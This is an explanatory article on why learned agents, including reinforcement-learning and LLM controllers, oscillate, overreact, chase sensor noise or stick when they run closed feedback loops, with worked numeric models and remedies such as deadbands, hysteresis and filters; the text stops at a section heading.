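# Oscillation and hysteresis when learned agents run closed feedback loops

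## Feedback loops and the ways an agent can mishandle one

In a closed loop, an agent's actions change what the agent observes next. Thermostats and cruise control work this way, as does the human pancreas, which releases insulin when blood sugar rises and glucagon when it falls. Engineers now also put learned agents in closed loops. These programs use rules learned in training to set cooling valves, order stock, quote prices or rank videos. Feedback lets an agent correct for events that nobody foresaw. However, a badly designed loop can oscillate or run away, and feedback can carry measurement noise from the sensor into the actions (Åström and Murray, *Feedback Systems*, 2006).

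Oscillation means repeated swings around a target caused by the loop itself rather than by outside changes. In hysteresis, a related effect, a response depends on past as well as present input. Engineers often build hysteresis in on purpose, but when it is unplanned, an agent may keep to a choice long after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

### The thermostat as a closed loop

Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses the example of a gas furnace heating a house when it is 50 °F (10 °C) outside. At 6 a.m., the setpoint, which is the temperature the thermostat should maintain, jumps from 55 to 65 °F. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the thermostat calculates the error, the difference between that measurement and the setpoint. Because the room is too cold, the gas valve opens and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses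 it. The valve closes once the room is slightly above 65 °F and opens again once it cools to slightly below 65 °F.

Åström and Murray give the simplest version of this rule. The heater runs at full power when the error *e* = *r* − *y* is positive and at minimum power when it is negative, where *r* is the setpoint and *y* is the measurement. Any rule that turns observations into actions is a policy, whether an engineer wrote it or a training process produced it. The controlled system is whatever the policy acts on, here the furnace and the house. A gentler policy makes the action proportional to the error, *u* = *ke*, where the gain *k* is the size of the correction per unit of observed error.

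The same chapter uses a car to show the benefit of feedback. A driver who fixes the throttle for 65 mph on the flat loses 5 mph on a hill with a 1% grade. A cruise control that measures the speed and corrects it with a gain of 10 loses only about 0.05 mph. That calculation leaves out delay. Real engines and rooms respond late, and when the loop has a delay, a high gain can make the result worse than no feedback at all, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals. Delay here means all the time between a decision and its visible effect, including the time the agent spends computing.

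### How learned agents enter the loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts an agent's policy to increase its total reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new situation. A footnote in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* equates RL's "agent", "environment" and "action" with the engineer's controller, controlled system and control signal. An RL agent is therefore a controller, and the reward determines what kind of controller it becomes.

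*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computes a chilled-water valve position between 0 and 100% every five minutes for air-conditioning units in hotels. Its reward subtracts a penalty for discomfort, which is zero while the temperature error stays under 0.5 °C and reaches its maximum at 2 °C. It also subtracts penalties for energy use above a target, for the opening of the valve, and for the size of each change in valve position. The last penalty matters most for steadiness, because without it a valve that moves once and a valve that moves back and forth all afternoon would earn the same reward if temperature, energy use and average opening were equal.

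An RL agent doesn't have to control equipment directly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes four roles for an agent in a heating or cooling plant: tuning the gains of an existing controller, replacing that controller, working with a planner that uses a model of the building, or supervising by issuing setpoints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live tests of supervision on commercial cooling systems, each lasting about three months. The agent learned offline, recommended setpoints to the existing controllers, and returned control to the plant's old rules whenever it had no safe action.

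By contrast, developers train a large language model (LLM) to predict text, usually with no particular heater or warehouse in mind. The model acts only when other software calls it. That software fills a prompt with current readings, sends it, and converts the reply into an action. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) includes such a prompt template, with blanks for the target, current and ambient temperatures. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) call a model every 60 seconds for a heater setting and a fan command. They instruct it to use "smaller control values when |e| is small", which describes proportional control but leaves the model to supply the gain.

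The model retains no memory between calls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the surrounding software (the harness) closes the loop, because it selects which past observations reach the next prompt. In the building controller that Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *ThermoLLM*, the model receives a new prompt every 15 minutes with the previous action and a record of the last ten steps, or two and a half hours. The same model could control the building differently if that record were changed.

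Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend keeping the LLM as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. They model three ways this arrangement differs from a thermostat. The LLM's computing time acts as delay. Its last output stays in force until the next successful call, even if the situation has changed. Identical prompts can also yield different outputs, which causes run-to-run variance, the difference between decisions when the same agent runs again under identical conditions. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the point about delay to tool use and adds that an agent that chooses among strategies introduces switching into the loop.

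Experiments do not always preserve these features. In a two-heater test, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) paused the emulated process for a fixed 30-second planning interval while the models computed. This removes computing time from the loop, whereas a real heater would keep running. The gap is larger for the hotel controller of Ali and colleagues, which runs "in shadow" on 104 units, logging its advice while the existing controller moves the valves. Every reading it receives reflects the existing controller's actions. Its own loop is open, so no length of shadow running can reveal an oscillation that the agent would cause.

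### Four faults in numbers

In the example below, an agent controls the temperature of a room with a setpoint of 20 °C and makes a decision every ten minutes. The numbers are invented, and the room is simpler than any real one because, when the action is a correction in degrees, the whole correction takes effect before the next decision.

| Fault | True temperature (°C) | Sensor reading (°C) | Action |
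|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flopping | 19.9, 20.1, 19.9, 20.1 | same | heater on, off, on, off |
| Overreaction | 16.0, 22.0, 19.0, 20.5 | same | +6.0, −3.0, +1.5, −0.75 |
| Noise chasing | 20.0, 19.6, 20.3, 19.8 | 20.4, 19.3, 20.5, 19.4 | −0.4, +0.7, −0.5, +0.6 |
| Sticking | 20.0, 20.6, 21.3, 22.0 | same | heater at 60% throughout |

Flip-flopping is the repeated reversal of a choice when no change in circumstances justifies it. Engineers call the rapid form chatter. For example, a heater that keeps switching on and off between 19.9 and 20.1 °C wears its switch with every reversal, though nobody in the room can feel the difference. Agents with only two options are prone to flip-flopping because they have no middle setting.

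Overreaction is a correction larger than the error or the information warrants. The agent in the table corrects by one and a half times the error. When the room is four degrees too cold, it adds six and overshoots by two. Each swing is half the size of the one before, so the temperature settles. An agent that corrected by twice the error would keep the room swinging between 16 and 24 °C. This is a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither dies out nor grows. A still stronger correction would make the swings grow. Delay can produce the same swings even with a moderate gain, because an agent that cannot yet see the effect of its last correction tends to repeat it.

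Noise chasing happens when an agent corrects for random measurement error as if it were a real change. The room in the third row started at exactly 20.0 °C and would have stayed there without the agent's corrections. The sensor's four readings were off by +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 degrees. The agent corrected for each reading in full, so the measurement errors became real errors in the room's temperature.

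Correcting for random error can make results more variable, as the statistician W. Edwards Deming showed with his funnel experiment. As the Deming Institute describes it, a person drops marbles through a funnel towards a target and tries various ways of adjusting the funnel between drops. One of Deming's rules, quoted in Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis*, is to move the funnel by −*z* from its last position if a marble lands at distance *z* from the target. If *s*ₖ is the random scatter of drop *k*, the marble lands at *s*ₖ with a fixed funnel, but at *s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₋₁ under the rule, because the funnel is still offset by the correction for the previous drop's scatter. If the scatters are independent, the variance of the landing points doubles. Deming called this tampering, which Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, defines as making harmful changes in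 reaction to chance events.

Correcting after every error makes results worse in the funnel experiment because the funnel never drifts. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had given excellent results for decades. When a process does drift, leaving it alone lets the error accumulate. The same correction can therefore be tampering in a stable process and good control in a drifting one, so the agent needs some estimate of how much of a reading is noise.

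Sticking is unwanted hysteresis, in which the agent keeps its choice after the evidence has changed. In the last row, a heater setting of 60% suited the cold morning, but the agent kept it after the sun came out and the room warmed by two degrees. A tester can look for hysteresis by presenting the same reading after two different histories and comparing the actions. An unchanging action alone does not prove hysteresis. Østensen and colleagues report two small language models that kept the fan running and the heater very low while the enclosure was several degrees too cold. This looked like sticking, but the models' explanations suggested that they were confused about what the fan and heater do, which would make their actions wrong regardless of the history.

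If a log shows repeated switching between on and off, the cause could be a single switching threshold, excessive gain or a noisy sensor, and each needs a different remedy.

### Swings that belong to the design

An ordinary thermostat also switches on and off repeatedly, and its temperature record is a regular sawtooth. Åström and Murray explain that on-off control oscillates because it overreacts when a tiny change in the error switches the heater between fully off and fully on. They add that the oscillation is often acceptable if it is small enough. The designer accepts some variation in temperature in exchange for a cheap device with nothing to tune.

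A thermostat's designer chooses part of the temperature swing. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, domestic thermostats deliberately switch on and off at different temperatures so that noise near the setpoint does not trigger the heater. In Exeter's simulated oven, the actual swing is considerably wider than this gap because the heating element stores heat. A competent designer allows for both the gap and the extra swing.

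GoldSim's *Behavior of a Deadband Controller*, a help page for simulation software, describes a pond that receives an average of 50 m³ of water a day. A controller keeps the volume between 2,975 and 3,025 m³ by switching an outflow of 60 m³ a day on and off. Without the daily noise in the inflow, the pond would take five days to fall through the band with the outflow on and one day to refill with it off, a six-day cycle. Doubling the outflow to 120 m³ a day would shorten the cycle to about 1.7 days, so the controller would switch more than three times as often to keep the volume within the same limits.

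Whether a swing is harmful thus depends on how large it is relative to what the task tolerates and on the drawbacks of the switching. A swing that keeps growing is harmful by any standard. A learned agent should also be compared with a hand-written controller that follows a simple rule on the same task. If a plain thermostat holds the room within one degree and the learned agent swings by half a degree with no more switching, the sawtooth pattern in the agent's record is not a fault.

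### Three loops that are easy to confuse

In the loop described so far, an agent with a fixed policy acts repeatedly in a situation that changes, partly because of its own actions. We mainly discuss this kind of agent here, including an LLM whose prompt carries a growing record of earlier steps while its parameters stay the same.

Training is also a feedback loop, in which the policy changes. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured these changes in RL agents learning Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). After a single training update, the action that the agent rated best changed in roughly 10% of all situations. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners had been that this much change would take 1,000 updates. Even in Pong, after performance had levelled off, about 5% of the choices still changed with every update. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement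 Learning* (2018) uses "chattering" for a version in which the parameters settle down while the policy keeps alternating. Churn stops when training stops, and the frozen policy may or may not oscillate. Some products continue training while the agent is in use, and Ali and colleagues run the two processes on separate schedules. Their agent computes valve positions every five minutes, while a learner updates a candidate policy at two in the morning and the system tests it on held-out days before any replacement.

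A third loop runs through the training data. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves never learns whether the rejected ones would have repaid, so its earlier decisions filter the data it uses to retrain the model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this an ML model feedback loop, which exists only if the decision affects which new examples enter the training set. Such a loop can confirm its own predictions, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). It cycles only when the model is retrained, often far more slowly than a controller acts, and it matters most for recommendation systems, which learn from clicks on items they selected.

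### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Control theory can prove that a given combination of gain and delay must produce swings, but the proof requires a mathematical model of the controlled system, which is hard to obtain for a building or a market. Controlled experiments don't require such a model. The experimenter holds outside conditions constant, so that any remaining swing must come from the loop, then measures how often the agent swings, how much its decisions differ from run to run, and whether a simple rule would have done better. Simulated markets place many agents in one loop, where each reacts to prices that the others have moved, and the experimenter has to determine whether instability comes from the agents' rules or from the simulator's own assumptions. Records of deployed trading, pricing, recommendation and routing systems involve real delays and real money, but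 news, weather and human decisions affect the same quantities as the agent, so an investigator must first show that the loop caused the swing.

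## Why delay, strong reactions and noise make a loop swing

The overreacting agent in the example above saw the full effect of each correction before making the next one. Most controlled systems respond later than that, and a one-line model shows the consequences. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at decision *t*. The agent sees the error as it stood *d* decisions ago and subtracts a fraction *k* of it:

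*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−*d*)

Here *k* is the gain and *d* is the delay. In this model, an error persists until someone corrects it, and corrections last, as they do for stock in a warehouse.

### Delay lowers the gain that a loop can tolerate

Suppose the error has stood at 10 for some time and an agent with a gain of 0.8 takes over.

| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
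| Error, *d* = 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Error, *d* = 1 | 10 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| Error, *d* = 2 | 10 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

Without delay, the error is almost gone after three decisions. With a delay of one, the error has fallen to 2 by the second decision, but the agent still sees 10 and subtracts another 8. The error then rings, meaning it swings around zero with shrinking peaks. With a delay of two, the agent subtracts 8 three times before it sees any improvement. The swings grow, and the error reaches −32 at decision 13.

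Substituting *x*(*t*) = λᵗ into the loop's equation shows where ringing turns into growth. It gives λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + *k* = 0, and the error dies out only if every root λ, real or complex, has a magnitude below 1. Levin and May (1976) showed in *A note on difference-delay equations* that the roots meet this condition exactly when 0 < *k* < 2cos(*d*π/(2*d*+1)). Matsunaga (1999) proved a more general version in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* by following the roots as the gain rises from zero. The limit is the first positive gain at which a root has magnitude 1.

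A stricter requirement is that the error return to zero without swinging at all. This requires a root λ between 0 and 1, so *k* must equal λᵈ(1 − λ) for some λ in that range. That expression is largest at λ = *d*/(*d*+1), where it equals *d*ᵈ/(*d*+1)ᵈ⁺¹, so any higher gain makes the error swing.

| Delay *d* | No swings if *k* is at most | Swings die out if *k* is below | Length of one full swing at that limit |
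|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 decisions |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 6 decisions |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 decisions |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 decisions |

With any delay, an agent that must not swing can use only about a quarter of the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. The values in the last column, 4*d* + 2, follow from Matsunaga's proof and can help diagnose a delay. For example, if an agent decides every ten minutes and the temperature swings with a period of about 100 minutes, the agent may well be acting on readings that are 20 minutes old.

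Delay in this model is measured in decisions, so 20 minutes is a delay of two for an agent that decides every ten minutes and four for one that decides every five. Moving to the shorter interval lowers the limit on the gain from 0.618 to 0.347. An agent with a gain of 0.5 would therefore settle if it decided every ten minutes but diverge if it decided every five.

These limits apply to an agent that responds only to the latest error it can see. An agent that also accounts for corrections that have not yet taken effect can use a higher gain. In the beer game, a supply-chain exercise with late deliveries, a player does this by counting the orders that have not yet arrived.

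A slow process can make a loop swing even without a pure delay. Åström and Murray simulate a process with three identical lags in series under proportional control. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 to 5 reduces the uncorrected part of a step change from 50% to 33% to 17%, but the response also oscillates more, and at a gain of 8 it is unstable. Power Magazine's *Troubleshooting and Solving Poor Control Loop Performance* describes the same trade-off in power plants, where engineers can always tune a loop to respond more slowly, but tuning it to respond faster eventually makes it oscillate.

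Conventional controllers oscillate too. In the 1940s, Ziegler and Nichols proposed raising a proportional controller's gain until the loop oscillates, then using half of that critical gain. In the one-line model with a delay, this is still about twice the highest gain that avoids swings. Åström and Murray criticise loops tuned this way for their lack of robustness. For controllers that also accumulate error, they give a newer rule that sets the gain to 0.16 of the critical gain, compared with 0.45 in Ziegler and Nichols's rule. A badly tuned hand-written controller would therefore make a poor simple-rule baseline.

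Gains can also add up across agents. If two agents each correct 60% of the same error with a delay of one, their combined gain is 1.2 and the swings grow, although either agent alone would settle. Power Magazine describes a boiler in which a pump and a valve each affect both water flow and pressure, so their controllers can begin to oscillate against each other. Matsunaga's theorem covers one form of this coupling, in which a correction to two quantities points at an angle away from the error. With a delay of one, an angle of 30 degrees lowers the gain limit from 1 to 0.684.

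### Noise turns corrections into errors

If the loop has no delay but the sensor adds random noise with variance σ² to each reading, the true error follows *x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*)*x*(*t*) − *k*·*v*(*t*), where *v*(*t*) is the noise in one reading. Each decision multiplies the variance of the true error by (1 − *k*)² and adds *k*²σ², and these effects balance when the variance is *k*σ²/(2 − *k*). Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the same expression for a running average that gives weight *k* to each new reading. The agent has in effect moved the controlled quantity by a running average of the noise.

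At a gain of 1, all of the sensor's variance ends up in the controlled quantity. The next reading adds its own noise, so the observed output has variance 2σ². This is Deming's funnel result, where the marble's scatter corresponds to the sensor noise. By the same formula, needless correction at a gain of 0.1 would raise the observed variance by only about 5%.

*Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) lists the experiment's other rules for moving the funnel. One rule places the funnel at −*z* from the target after a marble lands at *z*, regardless of where the funnel was before. Each landing point is then the negative of the previous one plus new scatter, so the marbles swing from side to side ever more widely. Another rule places the funnel over the last landing point, which produces a random walk. An agent could make the same mistake as the first rule if it chose a new setting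 without knowing its current one.

Delay increases the error a loop creates by reacting to sensor noise. At a gain of 0.8, the variance of the true error is 0.67σ² without delay and 2.57σ² with a delay of one step, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.24 °C without the delay and 0.48 °C with it. Each noisy reading starts a new oscillation before the last one has faded, so a loop that is stable in theory can keep swinging for as long as it runs.

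Run-to-run variance in an agent's decisions also makes the controlled quantity fluctuate, even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose the agent's corrections vary at random with variance ρ², independently from one call to the next. Without delay, the controlled quantity then has variance ρ²/(*k*(2 − *k*)), which is at least ρ². At a gain of 0.1 it is more than five times ρ², because the agent is slow to undo its own random moves. Lowering the gain helps against a noisy sensor, but it does not help against noise in the agent's decisions unless that noise shrinks with the gain.

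Extrapolating a trend from two noisy readings is even riskier, because their difference has twice the noise variance of a single reading (2σ²). Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which only 3.7% of controllers used the error's rate of change as well as its present and accumulated values. They say this is partly because extrapolation amplifies noise.

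Needless correction can also hide later faults. In *The Funnel Experiment*, Singer and Ben-Gal (2007) simulated a funnel that compensated for the average of the last two misses. Halfway through, they changed the distribution of the scatter. Two standard types of control chart raised no alarm, because the average landing point stayed on target. A third type, which first filters out the correlation between successive points, wrongly flagged more than 40% of the points from before the change.

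### The best gain depends on drift

The model can also quantify Macgregor's objection to the funnel experiment by comparing a stable process with a drifting one. If the true quantity, or its target, moves at random between decisions with variance *q*σ², the variance of the error becomes (*k*² + *q*)σ²/(*k*(2 − *k*)). The *k*² term comes from reacting to noise, and the *q* term comes from drift that the agent has not yet corrected.

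Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the best weight for a new reading when forecasting such a drifting quantity:

*k* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*)) / (2 + *q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*))

If each correction takes full effect before the next decision, the control error follows the same equation as the forecasting error, so the best gain for forecasting is also the best gain for control. That gain is 0.618 when drift and noise have equal variances and 0.095 when the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance.

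With equal variances, using the wrong gain of 0.095 raises the error variance from 1.6σ² to 5.6σ². With the small drift, using 0.618 raises it from 0.11σ² to 0.46σ². The sluggish agent's error variance rises far more in absolute terms, but the two mistakes are similar relative to the best achievable result. Sabatini (2026), in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*, likewise considers it less dangerous to overestimate drift slightly than to underestimate it. An estimator that assumes no drift gives its hundredth reading a weight of only 1% and eventually barely responds to new evidence, so sticking can arise from a calculation that would be correct if there were no drift.

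The best gain for noise is calculated without accounting for delay. An agent that used a gain of 0.618 with a delay of two would be exactly at the threshold of instability. Filtering the readings first does not avoid the problem entirely because, according to Power Magazine, a filter adds its own delay.

### Limit cycles from coarse actions

In the one-line model, a swing keeps a constant size only if the gain is exactly at the limit, which would rarely happen. On-off control produces limit cycles much more easily. Suppose an agent can only move a quantity up or down by one unit at each step, and picks the direction from the sign of the delayed error. From a starting error of 3.5, the error ends up cycling between −0.5 and 0.5 with no delay, between −1.5 and 1.5 with a delay of one step, and between −2.5 and 2.5 with a delay of two. A starting error of 103.5 leads to the same cycles.

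A fixed step acts as a higher gain when the error is small, because the step is then a larger fraction of the error. Large swings therefore shrink and small ones grow until both reach the same size.

Engineers use this behaviour to measure a loop's stability limit without a mathematical model of the process. Åström and Murray describe commercial controllers in which pressing a button replaces the usual control rule with an on-off switch. The loop quickly settles into a regular oscillation whose period is close to the one it would have at the stability limit. In the one-unit example, the cycles last 2, 6 and 10 decisions, the same as in the table of limits. The critical gain is roughly 4/π times the switch's amplitude divided by the output's amplitude.

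Coarse rounding can force a cycle even without delay. If a room loses 0.4 °C between decisions and the heater can add either 0 or 1 °C, neither setting balances the loss. To hold the average temperature steady, an agent must run the heater at two of every five decisions. The pond in GoldSim's example cycles for the same reason. Training cannot remove such a cycle, but finer steps would make it smaller.

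Friction can make an actuator move in jumps instead of smoothly. Power Magazine lists sticky valves among the leading causes of oscillation in power plants. A sticky valve stays put while the controller's command builds up, then jumps too far, and the same thing happens in the other direction. This cycle occurs only if the controller keeps increasing its command while the error lasts.

### Overshoot from accumulated error

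The proportional controller in the three-lag example left part of the step uncorrected at every stable gain. Adding a term that sums past errors removes this offset, because the sum keeps changing until the error is zero. In a survey that Åström and Murray quote, 97% of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper belonged to the family built around this idea.

When the actuator saturates, meaning that it reaches its physical limit, the sum of past errors can grow so large that the system overshoots its target. Engineers call this integral windup. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise control on a hill so steep that the car slows down even at full throttle. The car reaches the hill at 5 seconds and regains its set speed at 25 seconds. By then the controller has accumulated so much error that it still commands more than full throttle. The car overshoots its set speed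 and does not settle until 40 seconds.

According to the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*, a saturated actuator unavoidably slows the response because the engine has no more power to give, but it causes overshoot only if the controller fails to account for the limit. In Åström and Murray's simulation, a controller that accounts for the limit avoids the large overshoot. A learned agent could fail in the same way without keeping an explicit sum of past errors, if it raised its request every time its record showed a persistent error and had no reading of what the actuator was doing.

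### The gain of a learned agent

The equations give the combinations of gain, delay and action size that make a loop swing, whatever controller runs it, but they don't give a learned agent's gain. An engineer can read a hand-written controller's gain from its code, but a neural network or an LLM contains no such number, and its effective gain may change with the size of the error or the history in its input.

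A tester can estimate the gain by presenting errors of different sizes and dividing each correction by the error. Suppose an agent answers an error of 1 with a correction of 1, and an error of 4 with a correction of 2. Its gain is 1 for the small error and 0.5 for the large one. With a delay of two, the stability limit of 0.618 lies between these gains, so the loop will tend towards a limit cycle of intermediate size. An agent whose gain rises with the size of the error would be steady near its target but could diverge after a large disturbance, and a test that used only small disturbances would not reveal this.

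Even a correct estimate of the gain does not prove that the agent caused a particular swing. To test this, Power Magazine recommends switching the controller to manual, which holds its output still. If the swing continues, its source is outside the loop. If it stops, the controller was part of the loop that produced it, but another controller may have been too, because switching either of two interacting controllers to manual ends the swing.

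## How deadbands, hysteresis and damping steady a loop, and what they cost

Engineers can steady a loop without knowing the gain of the agent inside it. Ordinary software around a neural network or an LLM can smooth its input readings and withhold, shrink or delay its actions. Control engineers devised most of these remedies for hand-written controllers, and each has drawbacks.

### How wide to make a deadband

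With a deadband, the agent makes no new correction while the measured error lies between −*w* and *w*. Outside that range, it subtracts a fraction *k* of the error as before. The size of the sensor noise is a starting point for choosing *w*.

Suppose a room is exactly at its setpoint and the agent reads the temperature every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. The sensor's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and each reading's noise is independent of the others.

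| Half-width *w* | Chance that noise alone crosses it | False alarms per day | Average time for a true error of 0.6 °C to trigger a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation (0.3 °C) | 31.7% | 46 | 12 minutes |
| 2 standard deviations (0.6 °C) | 4.6% | 6.6 | 20 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations (0.9 °C) | 0.27% | 0.4 | 63 minutes |

SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the same figure for three standard deviations, one false alarm in about 370 readings. But wider bands delay correction. With the widest band, a true error of 0.3 °C would last more than seven hours on average before a reading crossed the threshold.

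A wider deadband makes false alarms rarer but also larger. A reading that crosses the widest band through noise alone is off by at least 0.9 °C, so an agent that corrected for it in full would push a room already at its setpoint at least that far away from it. An agent with a deadband therefore still needs a moderate gain.

Bernhardsson and Åström (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated the trade-off for a quantity that drifts at random and that the controller measures perfectly. Their controller resets the quantity to zero whenever it reaches the edge of the band, a distance *w* from zero. If the drift adds one unit of variance per unit of time, the average time between corrections is *w*² and the variance of the error is *w*²/6. Doubling *w* cuts the number of corrections to a quarter and quadruples the error variance.

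At the same average number of corrections, a conventional controller that corrected at fixed intervals had 4.7 times the error variance of the deadband. Part of that gap came from the instantaneous resets, but a periodic controller with the same resets still had three times the variance. The deadband does better because it corrects only when the error is large. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* later extended the result to noisy measurements and proved the strategy optimal for a single drifting quantity of this kind.

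A deadband can also be too wide. Power Magazine warns that a controller for a tank level, or for any other quantity that accumulates, will oscillate if its deadband is wider than the noise. Inside the band the controller leaves the valve alone, so if inflow and outflow don't quite match, the level drifts to the edge. The controller then adjusts the valve, which tips the balance the other way, and the level drifts back.

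### Two thresholds with a held action

An on-off controller needs a rule for what to do inside a deadband. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Advanced PID Control*, show two common modifications in the book's *Introduction*, a dead zone and hysteresis. A dead zone has a fixed action in the middle, such as heating and cooling both off. With hysteresis, the controller repeats its last action:

- heater on if the reading is below *r* − *h*
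- heater off if the reading is above *r* + *h*
- last action otherwise

A stray reading can still switch the heater, but switching it back takes a reading on the far side of the band, so noise that is small compared with 2*h* no longer makes the heater chatter.

The drawback is a wider swing, and delay widens it further. Suppose a room warms by 2 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off. With *h* = 0.5 °C and no delay, the temperature swings by 1 °C and the heater completes a cycle every 90 minutes. A delay of 20 minutes adds two thirds of a degree at the top and one third at the bottom, which doubles the swing to 2 °C.

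Infrequent decisions have a similar effect. In a version of GoldSim's pond where the controller could check the volume only once a day, the volume went well past both limits. When the controller checked ten times a day, the volume overshot them by much less.

The same rule works for an agent that chooses between two strategies by comparing their scores. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* proves that if the difference between the scores can't change faster than *M* per unit of time, thresholds at −*h* and *h* guarantee a time of at least 2*h*/*M* between switches. The drawback is that the agent sticks with the worse strategy for as long as its disadvantage is smaller than *h*, a limit the designer chooses.

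### A minimum time between switches

Switching can make a loop diverge even if every controller involved would be stable on its own. A stable controller may let the error grow for a while before it shrinks, and an agent that always switches during the growth never gets to the decline. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, start from the known result that stable linear systems remain stable together if the time between switches, the dwell time, is long enough. They prove that an average is sufficient. In any period of length *T*, the number of switches *N* must satisfy

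*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T*/*τ*

where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀ allows for occasional bursts. With *τ* of one hour and *N*₀ of three, an agent could switch up to 11 times in any eight hours, including several times in quick succession.

The minimum average dwell time *τ* depends on how much harm a switch does and how fast the loop recovers. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* gives the condition *τ* > ln *ν*/*γ*, where *ν* is the largest factor by which a switch can raise a chosen measure of the error and *γ* is the rate at which that measure decays between switches. If a switch can at most double the measure and it decays at a rate of 0.1 per minute, *τ* must exceed about 6.9 minutes. Delay reduces *γ*, and halving *γ* doubles the required dwell time. In the paper's simulation of two stable modes without delay, the calculated minimum was 1.30 seconds, and the loop actually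 became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. According to the paper, engineers may struggle to establish such constants for an LLM.

A strict minimum time between switches forces the agent to keep a bad choice until that time is up. Hespanha and Morse note that this can be disastrous in a nonlinear system, because the error can grow without limit before the agent may switch. Designers of adaptive controllers for such systems have therefore mostly used hysteresis. Hespanha and Morse analyse a version for a linear process, in which a supervisor keeps a running total of each candidate's squared prediction errors, with older errors counting for less. It switches only when another candidate's total, multiplied by 1 + *h*, is no larger than the current one's. With *h* = 0.2, the other candidate's total must be at least 17% lower.

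This rule guarantees an average dwell time of ln(1 + *h*)/(2*λm*), where *m* is the number of candidates and *λ* is the rate at which old errors fade. Adding candidates shortens that time, and raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles it. Making old errors fade more slowly also lengthens it, but then evidence from before a real change counts for longer.

### Filters lag behind the agent's own actions

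A low-pass filter replaces each reading *y*(*t*) with a running average:

*f*(*t*) = *f*(*t*−1) + *a*·(*y*(*t*) − *f*(*t*−1))

With *a* = 0.2, the noise in *f* has a third of the standard deviation of the sensor noise. However, the readings in the average have a mean age of four decisions, and this delay can do more damage than the noise did.

With no delay, the agent with a gain of 0.8 reduced an error of 10 to 2.0 and then to 0.4. If it acts on the average *f* instead of the latest reading, the error goes from 10 to 2.0, −4.7, −9.3 and −11.5 before it turns back, an overshoot larger than the original error. Much of the average still consists of readings from before the first correction, so the agent goes on correcting an error that no longer exists. In the delayed loop, a filter can make a stable agent unstable. With a delay of two decisions, this filter lowers the gain limit from 0.618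 to 0.525, so an agent with a gain of 0.55, which would otherwise settle, diverges.

The software can avoid this lag by shifting the stored average by the amount of each correction the agent makes, so that old readings no longer distort it. In the one-line model without delay, a low gain on the raw readings already has this effect, so an ordinary filter adds only lag.

### Reacting to the rate of change

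An agent can damp a swing by easing off while the error is still shrinking. It responds to *e* + *T*·d*e*/d*t*, a straight-line forecast of the error a time *T* ahead, instead of to the current error *e*. In a simulation in Åström and Hägglund's chapter *PID Control*, a loop that oscillated when it responded almost only to present and accumulated error became steadier as *T* rose to 0.7, but was less steady again at 4.5. The benefit was greatest for a process that naturally rings for a long time, such as a flexible robot arm. With a forecast, a model of such a process settled in about 2 seconds instead of about 1,500.

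Noise limits this remedy. If noise has 1% of the signal's amplitude but varies a hundred times faster, its rate of change is as large as the signal's. Engineers therefore filter the rate of change, which brings back some of the lag.

Forecasting errors from their recent trend helps little when delay dominates, because the coming errors depend on corrections already made, not on the trend. In the one-line model with a delay of one, correcting for the error plus its latest change, instead of the error alone, lowers the gain limit from 1 to 0.618.

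### Caps on the size of a step

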